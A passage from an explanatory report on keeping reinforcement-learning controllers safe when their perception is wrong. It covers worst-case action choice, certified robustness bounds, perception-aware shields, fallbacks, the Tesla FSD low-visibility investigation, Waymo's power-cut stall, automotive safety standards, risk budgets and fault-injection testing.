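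Accidental faults can have a similar effect, as with the car that reads every gap 20 m too long. Its average gap might look unusual over many journeys, but this would be noticed too late to prevent the first collision.

### Choosing the action with the best worst case

One way to contain undetected errors is to stop treating the observation as exact. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method they call CARRL, which shares its abbreviation with Wei and colleagues' training method but is unrelated to it. It works with a network that has already learned the Q-function, the expected return from each action in each state. At every step, the software considers all the true states within a distance ε of the observation o and chooses the action a with the highest guaranteed value:

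maximise over a, minimum over s within ε of o, of Q(s, a)

Suppose a car's sensor reads 40 m and could be wrong by up to 5 m. The values in this table are invented.

| True gap | Value of holding speed | Value of braking |
|---|---|---|
| 35 m | −60 | 5 |
| 40 m | 20 | 10 |
| 45 m | 25 | 8 |
| Worst case | −60 | 5 |

A policy that treats the reading as correct holds its speed, because holding speed scores 20 and braking scores 10. CARRL brakes, because the worst-case score is 5 for braking and −60 for holding speed. Averaging over possible situations, as ACAS X does, would favour holding speed if a gap of 35 m were only 1 per cent likely.

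CARRL also gives an upper limit on how far the chosen action's value can fall below that of the best action for the unknown true state. This limit is the highest value any action could have minus the lowest value the chosen action could have, which here is 25 − 5 = 20.

A real network has to be checked at every gap between 35 and 45 m, not just three, so the software passes the whole range through the network layer by layer. Where a layer's response bends, the software substitutes straight lines that enclose the bend. The calculated value is never above the true worst-case value but can be well below it, so CARRL may reject a good action.

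The guarantee holds only if the error stays within ε and the network has learned the correct Q-function. If the network overestimates the value of holding speed, CARRL still calculates a correct lower limit on the network's estimate, but the estimate itself is wrong.

Everett and colleagues suggest setting the error limit ε to twice the standard deviation in a sensor's datasheet, which covers about 95 per cent of normally distributed errors. At ten readings a second, roughly one reading every two seconds would still fall outside the limit. If the controller reads ten independent sensor values at once, all ten would be within the limit only about 60 per cent of the time. The datasheet figure also describes a working sensor, so it can't be used to estimate how large a broken sensor's errors could be.

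CARRL can help even where its guarantee doesn't apply. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an earlier paper on the method, noise reduced the average CartPole score from 199 to 141 out of 200. CARRL raised it to 180 with an ε of 0.05, although the noise level was 0.25. If the noise was spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25, as in the later paper, the errors in all four of CartPole's inputs would have been within ε, as the guarantee requires, in only about one step in 600.

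### How large an error can a guarantee cover?

Other methods guarantee either that a decision won't change or that a whole run will earn at least a certain reward. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* reviews several that use smoothing, in which the software adds random noise to the observation so that a small additional error makes less difference.

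One of these methods, CROP, averages each action's value over many noisy copies of the observation. It then calculates how far the observation can move before the best action might change:

radius = (σ ÷ 2) × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, and q₁ and q₂ are the two highest average values, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 2 m, q₁ is 0.8 and q₂ is 0.5, the guarantee covers errors of up to 84 cm. If q₁ is only 0.55, it covers errors of up to 13 cm. The guarantee is therefore weakest where two actions are almost equally good, such as at the distance where a car should begin to brake. It also doesn't show that the chosen action is safe, only that errors within the limit won't change it.

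Guarantees for a whole run limit the total error over all its steps. According to the review, Kumar and colleagues proved that the worst attack on a smoothed policy can be reduced to a single error at the first step. The calculation then only has to compare two bell curves, one shifted by the total error ε. If the smoothed policy completes a share p of its runs safely without an attack, its guaranteed share under attack is:

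guaranteed share = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε ÷ σ)

The table applies this to a policy that completes 99 per cent of runs safely with 2 m of added noise. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors.

| Total error | The same total as 100 equal errors | Guaranteed safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.1 m each | 97% |
| 2 m | 0.2 m each | 91% |
| 4 m | 0.4 m each | 63% |
| 6 m | 0.6 m each | 25% |

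These guarantees could cover a brief error of a metre or two, but not a lasting bias of even half a metre. Adding more noise would widen the range of errors covered, but it would also make the policy drive worse when its sensors are accurate. The policy may perform much better under attack than the guarantees require.

Franzmeyer and colleagues found a similar limit in experiments, where smoothing improved performance under attack by 61 per cent on average at a perturbation budget of 0.05, but by only 15 per cent at 0.2. They recommend detection for larger errors, although an illusory attack can be both large and hard to detect.

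Cautious training can raise the guaranteed minimum. The paper on risk-sensitive reinforcement learning trains policies to maximize roughly the average return minus a penalty for variation between runs. These policies generally had higher guaranteed minimums than policies trained only for the average, especially when the total error was large. But too large a penalty made the policies so conservative that the guarantee fell.

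### Shields that allow for wrong perception

A shield blocks or replaces actions it can't show to be safe. The basic design lists the permitted actions for each true state. This fails when perception is wrong, because the shield looks up the wrong state. If an aircraft is left of the taxiway's centre line and the camera system places it on the right, the shield may permit a turn further to the left.

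*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) replaces the perception network's single estimate with a set of possible states, using a method called conformal prediction. Engineers measure how highly the network scores the correct state in labelled images it wasn't trained on, then choose a cut-off score that keeps the correct state in the set in, for example, 95 per cent of cases. The shield permits only actions that are safe in every state in the set.

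For example, if the set contains "slightly left" and "on the centre line", going straight might be safe for both, so the shield would permit it. But if the set contains "far left" and "far right", every action may be unsafe for one of them, in which case the shield leaves the aircraft with no permitted action.

The 95 per cent figure assumes that the calibration images and the images in operation are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. Fog, a dirty lens, or a new policy that takes the aircraft to positions rare in the calibration data can break this assumption. Even when the assumption holds, the chance that 20 successive sets all contain the true state is only 36 per cent if errors at different steps are independent.

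The intended guarantee also covers only the next action. Under it, the controller could still keep the system safe after that action if its perception were perfect from then on.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) adds a memory of past observations and actions to the shield, and accounts for the limited data behind estimates of a sensor's accuracy. If a network correctly classifies 90 of 100 test images of a state, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 82 to 95 per cent. The shield keeps this whole range and calculates every belief about the true state that is consistent with the range and the history so far.

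In an example from the paper, the system is in state 1 or state 2, and the probability of state 1 is between 40 and 60 per cent. The camera system then reports a result that occurs 70 to 90 per cent of the time in state 1 and 20 to 40 per cent of the time in state 2. The lowest possible new probability of state 1 is:

(0.4 × 0.7) ÷ (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 54 per cent

The highest is 87 per cent. If an action is safe only in state 1, a shield that requires 60 per cent certainty blocks it. A single-belief filter using the middle of each range would calculate 73 per cent and permit the action.

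### Failing or getting stuck on a taxiway

Scarbro and Mangal tested the new shield on a simulation of an aircraft following a taxiway's centre line. They based the simulated perception errors on how often a real camera-based neural network had confused one position with another. A policy trained by reinforcement learning chose the actions, and when the shield blocked one, the software replaced it with a random permitted action. A run failed if the aircraft strayed too far from the line or its heading differed too much from the line's direction.

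The table shows results from 200 runs of 20 steps for each shield, using the setting that gave that shield its lowest failure rate. In the last column, an optimiser chose error probabilities within the plausible range to cause as many failures as possible.

| Shield | Random error rates: failed / stuck / finished | Harmful error rates: failed / stuck / finished |
|---|---|---|
| New shield | 25.5% / 21.5% / 53% | 27% / 34.5% / 38.5% |
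| Faster version that samples beliefs | 26.5% / 26.5% / 47% | 34.5% / 22% / 43.5% |
| Single-belief filter | 35.5% / 15.5% / 49% | 37.5% / 14% / 48.5% |

The single-belief filter is also Scarbro and Mangal's own method. The new shield failed less often than the filter but got stuck more often. With random error rates, the new shield is preferable if a failure is at least 0.6 times as bad as getting stuck. With the harmful rates, a failure has to be about twice as bad. That weighting seems reasonable for an aircraft that can wait safely on a taxiway.

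The difference in failures is only moderately strong evidence. Each shield's setting was the best of nine, so luck may have influenced the choice. With random error rates, a stricter setting of the new shield also failed more often, in 34 per cent of runs. Chance or the random replacement actions could explain this.

A shield can easily achieve a low failure rate by blocking almost every action. One that used only the latest observation failed in 8.5 per cent of runs but got stuck in all the others. In a separate comparison with different perception data, the conformal shield at its safest setting failed in 12.5 per cent of runs and got stuck in 85.5 per cent, while the new shield failed in 32 per cent and got stuck in 46 per cent.

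The new shield's formal guarantee is weak over many steps. If every permitted action must be at least 90 per cent likely to be safe, the guaranteed chance of avoiding failure for 20 steps is 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent. In the test with random error rates, 74.5 per cent of runs avoided failure. To guarantee a 99 per cent chance over 20 steps, each action would have to be about 99.95 per cent likely to be safe, which would probably leave the aircraft stuck most of the time.

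The calculations are also slow. They were practical for the taxiway task, which has 16 states, and for another task with 50, but not for two tasks with 82 and 344 states. A car in traffic has far more possible states than any of these.

A shield cannot recover information that the sensors never supplied. When two situations produce the same observation but require opposite actions, the shield has to accept a risk or block both actions. In the 50-state task, an agent has to avoid obstacles on a grid but receives only three different observations. The new shield reduced failures to 6 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the single-belief filter, but 80 per cent of its runs got stuck.

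A shield can also miss a fault that its model leaves out. If it is designed for a distance sensor accurate to within 2 m, it will approve the braking of the car whose sensor reads every gap 20 m too long. Widening the limit to cover this error would bring back the extra following distance that training on such errors requires, so a second, independent measurement of distance would be more useful.

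### What happens when a policy knows its perception is wrong?

A developer can include the reliability of the observation in the policy's input instead of overruling the policy. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) tested this in the CARLA simulator. The car had to drive 150 m along a straight road behind vehicles that braked periodically. Its policy could accelerate or brake, and received a simplified overhead view of the road from which the software sometimes removed other vehicles.

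The team trained three policies with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO:

| Training | Behaviour in tests |
|---|---|
| Correct view | Always crashed when the nearest vehicle ahead was missing from the view but the car behind was visible |
| Vehicles sometimes missing, no warning | Generally defensive, with more braking and larger gaps |
| Vehicles sometimes missing, with a label saying which | Larger gaps when a vehicle ahead was missing, smaller ones when the view was correct |

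The policy with the warning label braked less often than the policy without one in every type of test, and it usually followed more closely. The label therefore didn't make the policy more defensive overall. It allowed the policy to act cautiously only when needed instead of all the time.

Neither policy handled missing vehicles well. When a vehicle ahead was missing from its observations, the policy without a label either crashed or waited until time ran out. The policy with a label finished only a third of the tests in which the type of error kept changing, even though it had trained on this mixture of errors.

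The labels were also unrealistically informative. They were always correct, and a label marking the nearest vehicle ahead as missing reveals that there is a vehicle ahead. A real uncertainty estimate might indicate only that the image is unreliable. It could also wrongly rate the image as reliable, and a policy that speeds up when its perception seems reliable would then speed up when its perception is faulty.

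### When is it safe to slow down, stop or hand over?

Once software detects a defect, or a shield blocks every action, the machine needs a fallback. Slowing down is often the best first response for a car, because it leaves more time to correct a mistake. The safe speed depends on how far ahead a working sensor can confirm that the road is clear. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², a car can stop within 50 m at 78 km/h, within 20 m at 46 km/h, and within 10 m at 30 km/h. If no working sensor can confirm that the road ahead is clear for any distance, the car has to stop.

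But stopping isn't always safe. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a railway crossing is in greater danger than one that keeps moving. Reaching a safe place to stop requires some reliable perception. An attacker can also exploit an automatic stop, as Sato and colleagues did when they kept a vehicle waiting in front of a false wall.

Other machines need different fallbacks:

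| System | Possible fallback | When it can work | When it can make things worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Hover or land | Cameras or inertial sensors still show its movement | It holds its position using a spoofed satellite signal |
| Power grid | Use a conventional controller | That controller is less sensitive to the false data | The false data hides an overloaded line from both controllers |
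| Traffic signal | Use a fixed timetable | The timetable suits the current traffic | The timetable causes longer queues than the false reports do |
| Insulin pump | Pause insulin | Glucose may be low, and the pause is short | Glucose is already high, or the pause lasts for hours |

In the Cologne simulation, for example, switching to the fixed timetable after detecting the fake reports would have made the delays longer.

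The fallback also determines how many false alarms are acceptable. If a car drives slightly slower for five seconds after each of the 36 false alarms an hour, it drives slower for three minutes of that hour. A car that stopped each time would be unusable. A sensible design might slow down at the first sign of trouble and stop only when the evidence is stronger.

Scarbro and colleagues suggest aborting the operation or returning to manual control when a shield permits no action, and treating that situation as an early warning. But handing over control takes time. If a driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and take the wheel, a car at 25 m/s travels 125 m first, and it has to drive that distance safely with the perception that has just failed. A warning therefore has to come while the system can still drive safely. This is also an issue for Tesla's detection of degraded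 camera images.

As in a grid control room, handing control to a person helps only if that person has information the policy lacks. A driver can often see the road when a camera lens is smeared, but fog can obscure the view for both the driver and the camera. If a drone's operator has only its frozen video to go on, it may be safer for the drone to slow down or land using its remaining sensors.

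## What have road incidents shown, and what must a developer demonstrate?

On US roads, Tesla cars crashed after glare, fog or dust had degraded their camera images, and Waymo's driverless taxis held up traffic during a power cut while they waited for answers from remote staff. In both cases, the cars lacked information they needed. No published evidence links either outcome to reinforcement learning, but a learned policy in the same car would have faced the same problems.

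### Tesla cars in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. On 17 October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into how FSD performs in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which the car killed a pedestrian.

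NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. According to Electrek (2026), this is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The table compares the 2024 document with NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
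| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Further incidents to examine | – | 6 |

The vehicle count is an estimate of how many cars have the software, not how many have failed. The injury count is unclear. NHTSA's table lists two injury incidents but one injured person. Electrek reports one injury, while FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, mentions two injury crashes besides the fatal one.

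The investigation focuses on a detector meant to warn the driver when the cameras can no longer see well enough. Tesla introduced it in 2021, when it began removing radar from its cars. NHTSA found that in the crashes it had reviewed, the detector missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so it drove as if that part of the road were empty.

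The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its crash report on 27 June 2024, seven months later, and began developing an update to the detector the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but would not necessarily have prevented them, and would not have changed the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and had concerns about both the original and the updated detector.

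Nine crashes also can't show how dangerous FSD is in fog or glare. NHTSA would need to know how far cars drove with FSD in those conditions to calculate a crash rate, and would then need to compare that rate with the rate for human drivers in the same conditions. The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently.

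### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, set out in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several of them would be useful questions for any developer whose controller depends on a detector of bad observations:

- How far away can the system detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight?
- How long does it take to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and disengage?
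- Which conditions can it not recognise at all?
- How many true and false alarms does the detector raise, and how many real cases does it miss?
- How many of its training and test examples contain fog, glare or dust?

NHTSA also asked about changes intended to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused the system to miss more cases where braking was needed. A single accuracy figure could hide that trade-off.

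Another request concerns the warning itself. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver looking away from the screen could miss a silent alert even if the detector works perfectly. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla's public statements match what the system can do. One statement was that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and in another, chief executive Elon Musk claimed that it can operate in all conditions. Drivers who believe these claims have less reason to take over when they see fog ahead.

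The most discussed request is about a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to changes in the detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but this is weak evidence because the letter doesn't describe the document's contents.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. In its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and the changes to the detector. As of the memo's date, the agency had neither closed the case nor announced a recall.

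NHTSA's documents do not mention reinforcement learning. Tesla's release notes show that the company uses it, but not what part, if any, it played in the software versions involved in the crashes. NHTSA asked Tesla for the software version in each case. The agency describes failures to detect poor visibility and vehicles, which happen before the system chooses an action.

### Are cameras enough?

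Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two arguments Musk has made for using only cameras. The first is that Tesla's camera software became so good that radar added more noise than information. The second is that people drive with their eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks should be able to drive too.

The first argument has some basis, because radar can report objects that aren't there and miss stopped cars. If the camera and radar disagree, the software must choose between them, and a wrong choice can cause needless braking. Leaving radar out avoids that conflict but also removes a way to detect camera errors.

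The comparison with human eyes shows at most that vision can be enough in conditions where people drive safely. People also crash in fog, and careful drivers slow down when they can't see far. A camera-only car can do the same only if it detects that its view is poor.

Tesla also said in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes. NHTSA has asked for test results and a list of the cars that have it. Even if the technique works against glare, it may do little in thick fog or dust, where much of the light from a distant car never reaches the camera.

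Critics reply that radar waves pass through fog and dust much better than light does. Jalopnik says the same of lidar, but that overstates the case because fog and spray also reflect laser pulses. Electrek reports that Tesla removed radar against the advice of its own engineers. TAG24's *Tesla's "self-driving" systems under increased scrutiny as regulator expands probe* reports that competitors and many experts doubt that cameras alone are reliable enough, and that Waymo and other developers use laser sensors as well as cameras.

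The crashes don't settle the dispute, because nobody has published a test of the same software in the same conditions with and without radar. Such a test would have to count how often each version missed a vehicle and how often it braked unnecessarily. Radar might have detected the vehicles that FSD missed, but it is less clear that a low-resolution car radar would have helped in the pedestrian's case.

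Tesla's system deserves more criticism for failing to warn drivers in time than for lacking radar. A camera-only car could be acceptably safe if it always detected poor visibility early and slowed down. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver too late.

### Waymo's taxis in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the cut affected 130,000 customers at one point and describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

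Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains the cause. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that its choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but requests rose sharply and a backlog formed. Some answers came late, and Waymo accepts that these delays added to the congestion.

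Waymo does not use the word "stalled" or report how many cars stopped or for how long, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the 7,000 successful crossings.

The cars correctly detected that the traffic lights were dark, but another input, the confirmation, arrived late. Such a backlog grows quickly once requests exceed the staff's capacity. Suppose ten people each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 20 a minute. If 25 requests arrive every minute, 300 are waiting after an hour, and a new request has to wait 15 minutes. This delay can occur even when the radio link works perfectly.

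Waiting is a sensible response for one car with an unusual problem, but it works badly when hundreds of cars have the same problem at once, because each stopped car can block others. Stanford CIS, a university centre that studies technology and law, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others and that staff might need to move particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote system treats every car as a separate case.

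Waymo paused its service and had its cars pull over and park. It then began sending them information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross junctions without working lights more decisively, and started revising its confirmation rules. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported the planned update. Fewer confirmation requests would shorten the queue, but each car would then rely more on its own decisions at these junctions.

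Waymo trains its driving software partly by reinforcement learning. In its account of the incident, Waymo attributes the delays to the confirmation process and doesn't mention that training, so the incident is not evidence of a fault in a learned policy.

### What the standards ask for

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety rules and don't need NHTSA's approval before sale. The agency can seek a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, including EU members, require approval before sale. The ISO standards are voluntary in themselves, but manufacturers widely use them to prepare their evidence.

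| Document | Problem it addresses | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faulty electronics or software, such as a camera that freezes | Hazard analysis, failure rates, and tests of fault detection |
| ISO 21448 | Equipment that works as designed but is not good enough, such as a camera blinded by glare | A search for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, and tests in them |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors in AI components, such as a network that misses pedestrians | Requirements for the component and its training data, and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |
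| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attacks on a vehicle's electronics | Threat analysis, and protection for the life of the vehicle |
| UN Regulation 155 | The same, as a condition of approval | A certified process for managing cyber risks, applied to the type of vehicle |

ISO 26262 rates each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, and how easily the driver could prevent harm. Together, the ratings place the hazard at one of four levels, from A to D. At level D, the strictest, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one in 100 million hours. The Tesla crashes show why a developer should be careful when rating how easily the driver could prevent harm. A driver can act only after noticing that something is wrong, and an alert immediately before the crash leaves no time to act.

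Under ISO 21448, the developer has to look for known triggers of dangerous behaviour, such as a low sun on a wet road, and estimate the risk from triggers not yet identified. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, which would include a driver relying on the system more than its design allows. It sets no general failure rate, so the developer has to choose and justify a limit.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies these ideas to components that learn from data. A developer can't inspect a neural network line by line for the rule that makes it miss a car in fog, so the evidence of safety has to come largely from the data, the tests, and monitoring in use. For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, a sensible reading of the standard is that the simulator, its fault models and the reward need the same scrutiny as recorded training data.

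UN Regulation 155 lists attacks that manufacturers must consider, including forged satellite navigation messages, false identities in messages between vehicles, and tampering with what a sensor measures. The protection it lists for messages is to check that they are authentic and unchanged.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision. It requires a strategy for detecting weather that shortens the sensors' range and compensating for it, for example by slowing down or handing back control. The driver normally gets at least ten seconds to respond to a request to take over. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers assistance systems that the driver must supervise, and requires the car to monitor the driver's attention.

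Neither regulation covers a driverless taxi in a city. The UN forum for vehicle rules, WP.29, scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a wider regulation for automated driving systems. The draft requires audits, tests, reports of incidents in use, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. UN regulations normally take effect at least six months after adoption, so even if WP.29 approves the draft at that meeting, it would not be binding before about January 2027.

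### Defects that fall between the standards

Each standard starts from a cause of error, but a policy receives only the resulting observations. Some perception defects have no clear cause, and others have several causes that different teams analyse separately.

Small problems can combine. Suppose a camera's mounting has shifted by half a degree, which is within the workshop manual's tolerance. An object 50 m ahead then appears 44 cm to one side. In clear weather, the software may correct this by using the lane markings, but in fog too few of them are visible. Engineers can miss this combination because those who study component faults find the camera within tolerance, and those who study fog assume that it is correctly mounted.

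If the lead car in a platoon sends a wrong speed with a valid signature because its sensor has frozen, the fault is in one manufacturer's car and the crash may involve another's. The receiving car has no broken part, and its security check has worked as intended, so someone has to decide which manufacturer is responsible for considering this case.

Physical attacks on perception also fit poorly into the division between safety and security standards. Someone can put a printed patch on a traffic sign without breaking into any electronics, so a security team might leave the problem to the engineers who work on object detection. But the safety standard ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to the security standards. It is similarly unclear who should handle a laser aimed at a lidar, and interference from another car's lidar can have a similar effect without any attacker.

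Waymo's backlog of requests for help had causes partly outside the car. A car that stops and asks for help may meet its own safety requirements, but whether the street stays blocked depends on the number of remote staff and the order in which they answer. The draft UN regulation could help because it focuses on how a company manages safety, so an auditor can look at the remote staff as well as the car.

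A thorough developer can assign each of these cases to a team. This is easier if the developer starts from the form of the error, such as a frozen value or a missing object, because one test then covers several causes.

### A risk budget for one sensor

A risk budget divides the acceptable rate of dangerous failures among the parts of a system. Suppose a distance sensor develops a fault once every 10,000 hours. The car's checks miss 1 per cent of these faults, and 10 per cent of the missed faults lead to a dangerous action. The rate of dangerous failures is:

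(1 ÷ 10,000) × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per hour

One failure in 10 million hours is ten times the rate allowed by the strictest hardware target in ISO 26262. At that rate, a million cars each driven 300 hours a year would have about 30 such failures a year, compared with 3 at the target rate.

To reach 10⁻⁸, the developer could use a sensor that fails a tenth as often, reduce the proportion of faults that are missed to 0.1 per cent, or make the policy cautious enough that only 1 per cent of missed faults are harmful. Even then, sensor faults would use up the whole failure budget, leaving none for the computer and the brakes.

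An assessor might also object to the 10 per cent factor. The level set under ISO 26262 already reflects how often dangerous situations occur, so counting this again could make the sensor look safer than it is. Without the factor, the rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour, a hundred times the target.

Test driving can't confirm rates this low. If no failure occurs in n hours, developers can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3 ÷ n per hour. To show a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, a million cars would each have to drive 300 hours over a year, with no dangerous failure in any of them. Developers therefore estimate the three factors separately and multiply them, which is valid only if each estimate allows for the other factors.

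### Why the budget fails for attacks and shared causes

Glare can break that condition, because the same glare affects both the camera and a detector that judges the camera's images. Suppose the sun or fog blinds a camera once every 200 hours, the detector misses 10 per cent of these cases, and 1 per cent of the missed cases are harmful:

(1 ÷ 200) × 0.1 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

In this invented example, poor visibility causes 50 times as many dangerous failures as the faulty sensor. The hardware calculation would leave out all the failures caused by poor visibility, because no component has failed.

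Shared causes also limit how much a second sensor reduces the rate of dangerous failures. Suppose the car acts dangerously only when both sensors are wrong, and the second gives undetected wrong readings for one hour in every 1,000. If the sensors fail independently, the rate falls from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. But if 1 per cent of the dangerous faults come from a shared power supply or software error and affect both sensors, those faults occur at 10⁻⁹ per hour, and improving only the second sensor can't bring the total below that.

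Rates per car also hide failures that happen to many cars at once, because the average over a year might still look acceptable. A faulty software update can reach a whole fleet in the same night, much as the power cut triggered requests for help from many Waymo cars on the same day.

None of the three factors holds for attacks. An attacker who finds a way past the checks can use it every time, so the share of errors missed can rise from 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. The attacker can also make most of the errors harmful by waiting until a car approaches an obstacle. If attacks were as common as the sensor faults in the example, the rate could approach 10⁻⁴ per hour, a thousand times the original result.

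Nobody knows how common attacks will be, because that depends on people's motives and on the cost of the equipment. A record without attacks is a poor guide to next year if someone publishes a cheap method. ISO/SAE 21434 therefore calls for an assessment of how feasible an attack is, and one method it suggests is based on the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment the attacker needs. By that measure, attacking a moving lidar with a roadside device that tracks it is harder than reporting the largest possible number of false cars to a traffic signal.

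### Tests with deliberate faults

In fault injection, engineers deliberately put faults into a system and measure what it does. ISO 26262 recommends such tests for hardware and software. For a learned controller, a test could work as follows:

1. Choose a driving situation and run it without a fault.
2. Run it again with the same traffic and the same random events, and insert one defect, such as a frozen camera or a 20 m bias.
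3. Record when the defect began, when the software noticed it, when it warned the driver, and when the car or driver responded.
4. Record the smallest gap to other road users and the speed of any impact.
5. Repeat with other sizes, durations, starting times and combinations of defects.

How long detection and handover take matters as much as whether the detector succeeds. At 25 m/s, the car covers 125 m during a five-second handover, and a delay of 1.5 seconds in noticing the defect and warning the driver adds almost 40 m.

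The policy has to control the car during the test, because a recorded drive can show whether a detector identifies fog, but not what happens after the policy brakes too late.

Fault injection can estimate two of the three factors in the risk budget, namely the share of faults that the checks miss and the share of missed faults that cause harm. If the checks catch all of 300 randomly chosen faults, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that the checks miss fewer than 1 per cent of such faults. Showing a miss rate below 0.1 per cent with the same confidence takes about 3,000 faults without a miss. The developer has to estimate the third factor, how often faults occur, from other evidence such as component tests and repair records.

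A detector's overall miss rate applies only to the mix of faults in the test. If a test contains 290 blank images and 10 slow drifts, a detector that catches every blank image but no drifts has a miss rate of 3.3 per cent overall and 100 per cent for drift. Separate results for each type of fault are therefore more useful than one average.

Tests that start faults at random times suit accidental faults, but an attacker will choose the moment, as the adversary did in Xiong and Chang's simulation. A developer needs to test both random and attacker-chosen timing, and should keep the results separate, because tests with attacker-chosen timing don't estimate how often a crash will happen.

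Retraining can change a network's response to faults it previously handled well, so a developer has to repeat the tests for each new version. The tests also can't include defects that nobody has imagined. To find those, a developer needs road records of the sensor data, the software's interpretation of it and the car's actions. The gaps in Tesla's data and labelling show how difficult it can be to find crashes involving such defects, even in a large fleet.
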